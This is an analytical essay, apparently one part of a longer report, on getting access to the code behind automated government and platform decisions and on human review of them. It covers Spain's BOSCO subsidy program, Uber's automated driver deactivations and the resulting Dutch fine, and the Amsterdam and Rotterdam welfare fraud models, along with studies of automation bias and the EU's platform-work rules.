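Programmers wrote Spain's BOSCO program to apply conditions already set by a law and a decree, so its rules were not learned from data. The conditions govern the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills, which the decree sets at 35% for vulnerable households and 50% for severely vulnerable ones. An electricity supplier enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO reports whether the person meets the requirements. The supplier must follow the result, and a negative result comes with no explanation. In 2024 the Spanish data protection authority classified the result as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

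In September 2018 Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property. Civio received a functional analysis, which describes what the program does, and a set of test cases. According to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), these documents showed that the software was turning down eligible applicants. In court, Civio said BOSCO had refused widows the discount and demanded from large families a form of consent that the law did not require.

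Two lower courts refused access to the code. The first court thought that the two documents already showed how the program worked, and that anyone who disagreed with a refusal of the subsidy could challenge it. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) overturned those decisions in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). It did not rule on whether the alleged errors existed. It held that the reasons for an automated decision lie in the parameters built into the code, so a description of the program's functions is not enough to check whether it complies with the law. Applicants who receive no reasons can hardly argue against a refusal, an error in an automated program recurs in every similar case, and no independent authority was supervising such programs.

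The judges gave the state's objections less weight. The state had written BOSCO itself for a public purpose, so it had little commercial interest to protect, and it could require Civio to keep the code confidential. Releasing any program's code makes its weaknesses easier to exploit, so the judges reasoned that if this risk were always a sufficient objection, nobody could ever obtain source code. They added that outside scrutiny can also uncover weaknesses early.

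Civio won under Spain's transparency law, which anyone can use to request information from public bodies. CK could not have used such a law against a private credit agency. The Tribunal Supremo also noted that the GDPR's duty to explain differs from a duty to hand over source code, though it does not exclude one.

An invented fragment shows what Civio could do with the code. The decree raises the income limit if the applicant *or a member of the household* has a disability. Suppose the program contained these lines:

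```
limit = 12000
if applicant_disabled:
    limit = limit + 4000
if household_income <= limit:
    approve
else:
    refuse
```

The software would refuse a family with an income of €14,000 and a disabled child, although the family's correct limit is €16,000. Anyone who compares the second line with the decree can see that the programmer forgot the rest of the household. This comparison proves the error for every family in the same position, without any statistics. It would not reveal a wrong income figure in the tax agency's database, because the family needs to see its own data to find that kind of error.

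Despite the judgment, Civio still did not have the code by the end of 2025, according to its annual review.

### What source code leaves out when a model is trained

As a fallback, Civio had asked for only the part or line of code that makes the decision. In the example above, a few lines contain the whole mistake. For a neural network that screens passengers, the equivalent would be something like "if the score is above 0.9, flag the traveller". The lines before it would multiply and add numbers in the same way whether the network was assessing passengers, borrowers or welfare applicants. Two networks with identical code could treat cash payments in opposite ways because their weights differ.

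Publishing the weights as well would let an expert recompute any score, but there would still be no line of code to compare with a decree. BOSCO translates an existing rule into code, so an examiner can check whether the translation is faithful. Training derives a model's rule from past cases, so an examiner has to ask whether the rule itself is justified, and much of the evidence is in the data. Suppose a model is trained on customs searches, and officers mostly searched passengers arriving from one city. Most of the smugglers they caught would then come from that city, and the model would learn to give passengers from there higher risk scores. The code would not reveal this, and the weights would not show that the officers' habits were the cause.

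To examine a trained model as thoroughly as Civio wanted to examine BOSCO, someone would need most of the following:

| What the authority would disclose | What an examiner could check |
|---|---|
| The code and weights of the version in use on the day | Whether the model really produced the stated score |
| Every feature and how the program calculates it | Whether the model uses forbidden data or close substitutes |
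| The training data, and what counted as a confirmed case | Whether past searches or decisions distorted what the model learned |
| The training program and its settings, including random starting numbers | Whether retraining gives the same model, and whether other defensible choices change the result |
| The threshold and the reasons for it | How many wrong matches the authority was willing to accept |
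| Test results, and a way to run new cases | How often the model is wrong, for whom, and how it treats unusual cases |
| A record of all versions | What changed between one decision and the next |

The Spanish judgment would not automatically secure all of this. The court ordered access partly because BOSCO's source code contains no personal data about applicants. Training data usually consist of personal records, and in passenger screening they would include travel histories and suspicions about named people. An authority could not simply publish them, so a regulator or a court-appointed expert would have to examine them confidentially. The Tribunal Supremo did cite a 2022 Spanish equality law that mentions training data, but that law only calls on public bodies to promote mechanisms for reducing bias and increasing transparency where technically feasible.

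The Digital Freedom Fund's *Hidden automated decisions for social services* reports that Civio is preparing new requests based on the judgment, including for algorithms in the social security system and the public employment services. In 2018, Civio requested the source code of the application "currently in production". If one of these algorithms is a trained model, an agency could answer a request worded that way with a few pages of code for generic arithmetic. Civio would do better to ask specifically for the weights, the features and the history of the training data.

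## Uber's account deactivations: what counts as human correction

Spanish electricity suppliers had to follow BOSCO's result, so nobody could claim that an employee had made the decision. Companies more often say that software only raises a suspicion and that their staff decide. If that is true, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and usually neither does the right to an explanation. Uber has fought over this point for years, in court against drivers it accused of fraud and, since August 2026, against a fine of €824,990,000.

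### The complaint and the fine

Brahim Ben Ali drove for Uber near Lille until 2019, when he lost access to the app without explanation after he had organised protests. According to Swissinfo's *'I'll be AI's worst nightmare'*, he suspected an algorithm had cut him off, and he turned to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. He could not check, because only Uber knew whether an employee had looked at his account.

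The case that led to the fine began when 171 French drivers reported similar problems to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Ligue complained to the CNIL in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021 (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The AP decided on the fine on 17 August 2026 and announced it on 21 August.

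The AP found that Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them, and deactivated accounts between 2018 and 2022 without any human assessment. The software could deactivate an account for a low customer rating or for suspected fraud, for example when it flagged a driver as having taken a detour to raise the fare or accepted a trip without intending to complete it. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) quotes the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

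| | Suspected fraud | Low customer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence for the driver | Temporary deactivation | Temporary deactivation, and permanent deactivation if ratings stayed low |
| The AP's finding | No human took part | No human took part |
| Uber's reply | Suspensions were usually brief, and a human reviewed the case before any permanent deactivation | Uber never automated permanent deactivations |

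The word "first" in Verdier's statement is important. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, concludes that a human must remain available to step in when people think the automation has treated them unfairly. That is enough only if one of Article 22's exceptions applies, such as necessity for a contract or explicit consent. Otherwise a human has to decide before the driver loses the account, and an appeal afterwards does not cure the breach.

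The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. This made the lack of human review harder to challenge, because a driver who assumes that an employee has already studied the case has little reason to request a review. In an AP survey reported by PPC Land, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that the law entitles them to have a person step in.

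### What Uber disputes

Uber's appeal was still pending in November 2026. The company told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, 2026) that the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that drivers now get human reviews and can appeal. The AP agrees that the violations have stopped.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, by Sterling for Reuters, reports Uber's statement that it deactivated 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud. The AP has not published a total. A court may well reduce the fine if few people were affected, but a small number does not make the decisions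 lawful. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the maximum is 4%.

The disagreement about permanent deactivations is factual, and Uber could settle it with records showing, for each of the 126 drivers, which employee opened the file, when, what they looked at and what they decided. If such records are missing for decisions made in 2021, Uber will find it hard to reconstruct them now. The outcome also matters for compensation, because the founder of PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Sterling that the group is preparing a class action.

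### Two employees in Kraków

Dutch courts had already examined Uber's human review in other cases. London drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), sued after Uber permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its software only detected possible fraud. It said a specialised team then investigated, and two of the team's employees had to agree before the company closed an account.

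In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The court had not tested whether the account was true. Under Dutch civil procedure, a court treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the drivers had not contested this one. They could hardly have done so effectively, as they had never seen the team at work. Because the court accepted that humans had intervened, it also denied the drivers information about the algorithm.

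On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers, finding that Uber had not shown that the human review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". By then Uber had described the procedure in more detail. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the software applied dozens of rules, and that internal protocols required employees to consider other facts as well as its findings. But Uber did not explain how employees had influenced these particular decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that there were no examples or figures for cases in which it had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

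The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the judges thought made real human involvement plausible. This is rather weak evidence, because an employee can listen to a driver without having the power to reopen his account. Uber would have been more convincing if it had shown that such interviews sometimes ended in a driver's favour.

The court decided a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. In both cases it limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human takes the final decision, and he cites a 2020 case in which the Austrian authority granted an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. The narrow reading also gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer, since even one who changes nothing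 could remove the duty to explain. Under the SCHUFA judgment, which came eight months later, a score counts as the decision when a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud flag that Uber's own staff almost always follow could arguably count as the decision too.

The drivers did not immediately get their information after winning on appeal. In October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling in two drivers' cases. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account by the union ADCU, puts the resulting penalties at €584,000.

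### What a reviewer needs in order to correct anything

European data protection guidelines, which Metikoš cites, require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. According to PPC Land, the AP's guidance on meaningful human intervention, published for consultation in March 2025, adds that reviewers must use that authority when a case warrants it. Such guidance interprets the GDPR but does not bind the courts. Two invented drivers show what following the guidance would require.

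Suppose the software flags a driver for three detours. A reviewer who sees only a high fraud score and three routes that were longer than expected can do little except agree, because the routes really were longer. To find the mistake, the reviewer needs other information, such as a notice that a bridge was closed that evening or the driver's own account. Somebody therefore has to ask the driver before the decision becomes final.

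The other driver has an average of 4.55 stars from 100 ratings, and the company deactivates anyone below 4.6. Five of the ratings are one-star ratings from an evening when the app overcharged passengers. Without them, the average would be 450 ÷ 95, or about 4.74. The program calculated the average correctly, so a reviewer who may only check the arithmetic has to confirm the deactivation. To correct it, a reviewer needs the power to set ratings aside, even though the written rule makes no exception for them.

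Reviewers also need time. If two employees must both examine 400 flags in an eight-hour day, they have 72 seconds for each, which is not enough to read a driver's reply and compare it with a map. Requiring both to agree may not help much. If each misses 80% of the wrong flags and they work independently, 64% of the wrong flags will get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and goes along with it, 80% will.

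An outsider can check some of this from a record of how often reviewers overrule the software, but the rate is easy to misread. Let $e$ be the share of flags that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch, and $f$ the share of correct flags that they mistakenly dismiss. They then overrule this share of all flags:

$$r = e\,c + (1-e)\,f$$

Suppose reviewers overrule 20 of 1,000 flags and never dismiss a correct one. That 2% rate could mean that only 20 flags were wrong and the reviewers caught them all, or that 200 were wrong and 180 innocent drivers lost their accounts. A regulator could find out which by having independent investigators re-examine 100 randomly chosen cases in which the reviewers agreed with the software. The investigators would find no innocent drivers if the reviewers had caught every wrong flag, and about 18 if they had caught only a tenth.

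A dismissal rate near zero is still a reason to look more closely, unless the company can show that its software is almost never wrong. In air passenger screening, reviewers dismiss at least five in six matches, so they evidently do more than approve them. Uber gave the Amsterdam court no comparable figure for its reviewers in Kraków.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Even reviewers with enough authority and information may follow a machine's wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 breast X-rays, each shown with a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the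 right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. All of them could see the X-rays, so access to the underlying evidence did not prevent these errors.

In a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre that came closer to the decisions the GDPR covers, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated by gender, others from one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less biased choices, although participants' own prejudices still affected those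 choices. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

This result is unsurprising because discrimination is a pattern across many cases, and a recruiter who sees one man ranked above one woman usually cannot tell whether gender was the reason. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on individual reviewers to find group bias, which outcome testing can detect much more easily. It is weaker evidence about whether a reviewer would notice a closed bridge or somebody else's missed payment.

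People may not defer to computers more than to other advisers. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who defers to any confident adviser will still pass on the software's mistakes. The civil servants also took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had drawn wide attention to the dangers of such systems.

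The most encouraging evidence comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare workers see a computer-generated risk score when they decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, the fault produced wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores that workers had seen with the ones the system should have shown. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had information about the allegation and the family that did not depend on the score. The Kraków team might have had similar independent information if it had regularly spoken to drivers.

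The way a company presents a recommendation also affects how readily reviewers follow it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with ones lower in carbohydrates. Participants who had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it followed wrong suggestions less often than those who immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. Participants also liked the most effective designs least. Swapping ingredients is very different from closing somebody's account, but a company could easily copy the method by having reviewers record their own judgement of the trips before they see the fraud score.

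### Can a duty of review make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that these weaknesses make oversight rules harmful. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, such as recognising which predictions are wrong. He argued that the promise of a human check still lets governments adopt flawed or controversial algorithms that they might otherwise have to justify or abandon. When something goes wrong, the agency can then blame the employee at the end of the process.

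Green writes about governments, but the 2021 Uber judgment closely illustrates the same problem. A description of two employees was enough to take the decisions outside Article 22 and deny the drivers an explanation. The review made the system lawful even though no one had shown that the review corrected any errors.

Green, who does not want algorithms to decide alone, proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to examine and reject the proposal. For a company like Uber, providing that evidence would mean testing the Kraków team on cases with known answers before relying on it, as Dratsch and colleagues did with radiologists.

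In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers are often incompetent or have bad incentives, but replies that democracies have long dealt with fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions. They require officials to give reasons, limit their terms, share decisions among several people and let courts review the result. Laux would apply similar principles to the people who oversee AI. On this view, the experiments are a reason to put checks on lone reviewers rather than to abandon review.

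The two positions overlap, since both require the organisation to prove that its reviewers are effective. Green is right that human review should not be used to justify a doubtful system. But even an excellent system will sometimes lack a decisive fact, such as a bridge closure, that no test before launch could supply. A driver deactivated as a result needs a person who can consider that fact and reopen the account. The Allegheny workers' example suggests that people can do this part of the job reasonably well.

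### A stricter rule for platform workers

EU legislators have gone further for people who work through apps. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Unlike Article 22, it makes no exception for contracts or consent, so a platform could not defend an automatic fraud suspension by pointing to its terms of service. It also covers even brief suspensions.

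The same article addresses several of the weaknesses in Uber's procedure. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, and these staff need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. They must also be protected from dismissal or discipline for using that authority. This protection addresses a problem that came up in the Joint Research Centre's interviews, because employees who put the company's interests first may be protecting their jobs. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their systems affect workers and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

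Article 11 then requires the platform to give the individual worker written reasons no later than the day a suspension takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise and substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off. One driver's successful complaint can therefore lead to changes that help other drivers, which the GDPR does not explicitly require.

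The rights in Article 11 do not cover people who count as business users under the EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules on suspensions. Some self-employed drivers may fall into that group. The directive also does not define how much thought a decision "taken by a human being" requires, so a platform could have an employee click "confirm" every 72 seconds and claim to comply. Courts would then have to ask for the same kind of evidence as the Amsterdam judges did.

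Member States had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) noted in August that they were still working on it. Until a country has done so, drivers there generally have to rely on Article 22.

### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The wording of Article 22 may soon change. It is now written as a right with exceptions, which the Court of Justice has read as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

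The conditions would match today's exceptions, but the one for contracts would become easier to meet. An automated decision must currently be necessary for the contract, and data protection authorities take this to mean that no less intrusive method would work. A driver can therefore argue that Uber could have had a person look at the ratings. Under the Commission's text, a decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it.

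According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under this wording. That is probably true of the ban on solely automated decisions. Uber could have argued that it needed to suspend suspected fraudsters at once to perform its contracts, and that it didn't matter whether an employee was available to decide. It would still have had to show that the suspensions were necessary in other respects, which seems harder for a driver with slightly low ratings than for one who appears to be stealing. The proposal keeps the duties in Article 22(3), so Uber would still have owed drivers human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. The finding that it had not informed them properly would hardly have changed.

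The rewrite would matter more for decisions that a person could not practically make in advance. In a Dutch collective action, De Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber also breaches Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay for each ride and choosing who is offered it. An employee who can spend an hour on a fraud case cannot do the same for every ride request while the passenger waits. The foundation argues that none of the current exceptions applies. The Commission's version would give Uber a stronger defence, and the dispute would shift from whether a human made the decision to whether drivers can get a real correction afterwards.

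The rewrite may never become law. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament has not yet settled its own. The current Article 22 still applies, including to Uber's appeal.

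## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: checking outcomes and checking reasoning

The City of Amsterdam immediately handed over the code and documents behind its welfare fraud model when journalists asked for them in January 2023, whereas Uber's drivers fought for years to learn how the company had decided to suspend them. The model, Smart Check, selected welfare applications for investigation. The city had made it readable, tested it for bias and corrected it, but abandoned it in November 2023 after a trial on real applicants. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, reconstructed what had happened. Because outsiders could examine both the model and its results, the case shows what each kind of check can find.

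### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model to take over the caseworker's first screening, send fewer people to the investigators and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay it.

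Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model that gives each feature its own readable curve. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. The program added up the features' contributions and labelled an application "investigation-worthy" if the score exceeded 0.56. Under the procedure described in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an employee then checked whether the case merited investigation, a colleague investigated it, and someone else decided on the benefit.

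Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe 'algoprudentie' kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, still call this model partly a black box, because the city could justify the size of each contribution only in statistical terms. Suppose three registered addresses raise an applicant's score. If she asks why, the city can answer only that investigators more often found errors in the files of similar people. This is a weak reason, but she can at least check whether she has three addresses. Meuwese and colleagues also point out that the city never explained why it needed machine learning, when written rules would have been easier to explain.

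The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. The city admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgement. The model therefore learned to predict what investigators had concluded, which is not always the same as whether an application was wrong.

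### Rotterdam's opaque model

Rotterdam had used a much less readable model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which existing welfare recipients to investigate. It combined 500 decision trees and 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. To find out what gender contributed, journalists at Lighthouse Reports had to run the model on two copies of the data, one with everyone changed to a man and the other with everyone changed to a woman. It flagged the women 1.25 times as often as the men.

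Age had the most influence on the score, and younger people received higher scores. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of that size would have had about 880. The journalists could find this out only because Rotterdam had accidentally included real training records in a file of charts. They had no data on whom the model had wrongly flagged, so they could not calculate error rates for different groups.

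Some of the faults were visible without an experiment. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that Rotterdam could have identified its model's biases before using it by examining the model's categories. The argument is convincing for the roughly 20 language variables, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination based on origin. It is less convincing for the shortage of young people, which nobody could have noticed from a list of categories.

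### Approval from experts, objections from recipients

Before testing Smart Check, Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. The city also had its own 2022 *Fairness Handbook*, which *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) lists among the Dutch public sector's tools against bias.

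The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, disagreed. Its objections persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but in March 2022 the committee called for an end to the project. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate. A lower error rate would weaken this objection but not answer it, because the committee questioned whether the city should profile all applicants to find a few fraudulent ones. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, later complained that elected politicians had heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

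### What group error rates can reveal

Even a readable model needs an outcome test, as an invented example shows. Two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 100 applications in each group are faulty.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications the model flags | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Correct applications the model flags | 90 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 5% |
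| Share of flags that are wrong | 90 of 160, or 56% | 45 of 115, or 39% |

The false-positive rate is the share of people with correct applications whom the model flags. Suppose an innocent person in group A is twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group B. Nobody could discover this just by reading the model. For example, the model might have no feature for group membership but add points for several registered addresses. The same rule applies to everyone, but people in group A move more often, so they tend to get more points. To find the difference, an examiner needs to know who belongs to which group and which flags were wrong.

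The rates do not show whether the city treated any particular person correctly. One of the 90 people in group A may have three addresses on file because a clerk entered the same flat twice under different spellings. Someone has to open that file to find the mistake. The city could also close the gap between the groups by flagging another 45 innocent people in group B at random. Both false-positive rates would then be 10%, but the city could not give any of those 45 people a reason for investigating them.

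### The first bias test

In May 2022 the city ran Smart Check on recent applications, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The table shows the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as Lighthouse Reports published them.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
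| False-positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but Dutch applicants worse by the last. The measures conflict because experts considered a larger share of non-Dutch applications worth investigating, about 60% compared with about 47% of Dutch applications. Both shares can be calculated from the table. For example, the model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants, which was 43.88% of those with nothing to investigate, so about 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate.

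The general relationship is:

$$\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} \times \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{FDR}}{1-\text{FDR}}$$

Here FPR is the false-positive rate, TPR is the share of faulty applications that the model finds, $p$ is the share of applications that are faulty, and FDR is the share of flags that are wrong. If $p$ differs between two groups and an imperfect model has the same TPR and FDR in both, its FPR must differ between them. In the invented example, $p$ was 10% in both groups, so this conflict did not arise.

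The formula rules out making all these measures equal at once, but a better feature could still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in inferring that reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another. The choice of measure is still political. Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly.

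By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they made the opposite mistakes, wrongly selecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

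All these figures are reliable only if the experts were right about which applications deserved investigation. If they judged the same irregularity more severely in a non-Dutch applicant's file, they would have counted some wrong flags as correct ones. The model would then seem to treat non-Dutch applicants more fairly than it did.

### Correcting the model

The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which means counting some old cases more heavily than others. The following invented numbers show how a common version of the method works. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 50 of 100 Western applicants carry the label "investigation-worthy". If the label were unrelated to nationality, each group would have 55. The program therefore counts each of the 60 as 55/60, or about 0.92 of a case, and each of the 50 as 55/50, or 1.1 cases. It adjusts the weights of the remaining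 applicants in the opposite direction. When the program fits the model again, features that are more common among non-Western applicants, such as a particular housing situation, become less strongly associated with the label.

Someone who read only the finished curves would not know that the developers had done this. A curve might be low because a feature predicts few errors or because the correction lowered it, and only the development records could show which.

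On the old applications, reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not tested for that. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, an article from the Dutch statistics office CBS, reports that a researcher working at the city in 2020 had already concluded that formulas for making algorithms fairer do not always work as promised, and that much depends on the quality of the original data.

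Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned about combinations of characteristics. The model could, for example, wrongly flag 15% of migrant women, 5% of migrant men, 5% of other women and 15% of other men. If the four groups were the same size, the rate would be 10% for both migrants and non-migrants, and 10% for both women and men. Testing each characteristic alone would show no difference, even though migrant women would be wrongly flagged at three times the rate of migrant men.

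### The pilot

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on almost 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although its purpose was to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

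Lighthouse Reports think the threshold was too low, since the model flagged many more people wrongly than it missed. The training data offer an explanation. In a set where half the cases are investigation-worthy, an accurate score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that the application deserves investigation. If the true share among new applicants is closer to the 7% that caseworkers flagged, the same score means much less:

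$$\text{odds} = \frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096$$

These odds correspond to a chance of about 9%. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that faulty and correct applications otherwise look the same in both sets. But a reviewer could have calculated it before the pilot from the documentation alone, and the city could then have raised the threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it may have been chance. In a hypothetical pilot of 800 women and 800 men, the model might wrongly flag 122 women and 100 men, or 22% more women than men. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about one time in nine even if the model treated women and men alike. A small pilot can therefore give reason to suspect bias without showing whether the model is biased. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing and acknowledged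 that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate.

The city also lacked a good comparison between Smart Check and its caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Both accounts could be true if that person only checked the model's suggestions, but the city would still not have known whom caseworkers would have chosen on their own.

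Outsiders could check much of this because the city ran tests the journalists had designed and gave them the totals without releasing personal data. The journalists had to trust the city's totals because they could not inspect individual cases. The tests also revealed poor record-keeping. The city could not reproduce its split of the data into training and test sets, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report. The public was less well informed. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists fairer treatment and better selection among its advantages.

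### Good results for a bad reason

A model can also pass an outcome test because of an accident in the data. Suppose an old online form leaves out a question about savings, so many people who use it submit incomplete applications. Of 1,000 applicants, 115 use the form, and 70 of them submit faulty applications. The model learns to flag everyone who used the form. It finds 70 of the 100 faulty applications and wrongly flags only 45 of the 900 correct ones, as many as in group B above.

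The city then adds the missing question, and only 12 of the next 115 people who use the form make an error. The model still flags all 115, so 103 of them face an investigation for no good reason. An outcome test would reveal the problem only after many of these investigations. Someone who had read the model beforehand would have seen the form among its features and could have asked why it mattered.

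Rotterdam's data could have produced a similar accident. The city had chosen people for investigation partly at random, partly because of anonymous tips and partly through campaigns aimed at particular groups. Lighthouse Reports explains that if tips uncovered more fraud than campaigns and more often concerned women, the model would have associated women with fraud even if they committed no more of it than men. A test on cases selected in the same way would have made that association look correct.

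Reading the model also does not guarantee that its errors can be predicted. Smart Check's curves showed exactly how it would score any application, but not that its errors would fall on different people in the pilot. To predict that, the city would also have had to know how the new applicants differed from the old ones.

### The case for judging results

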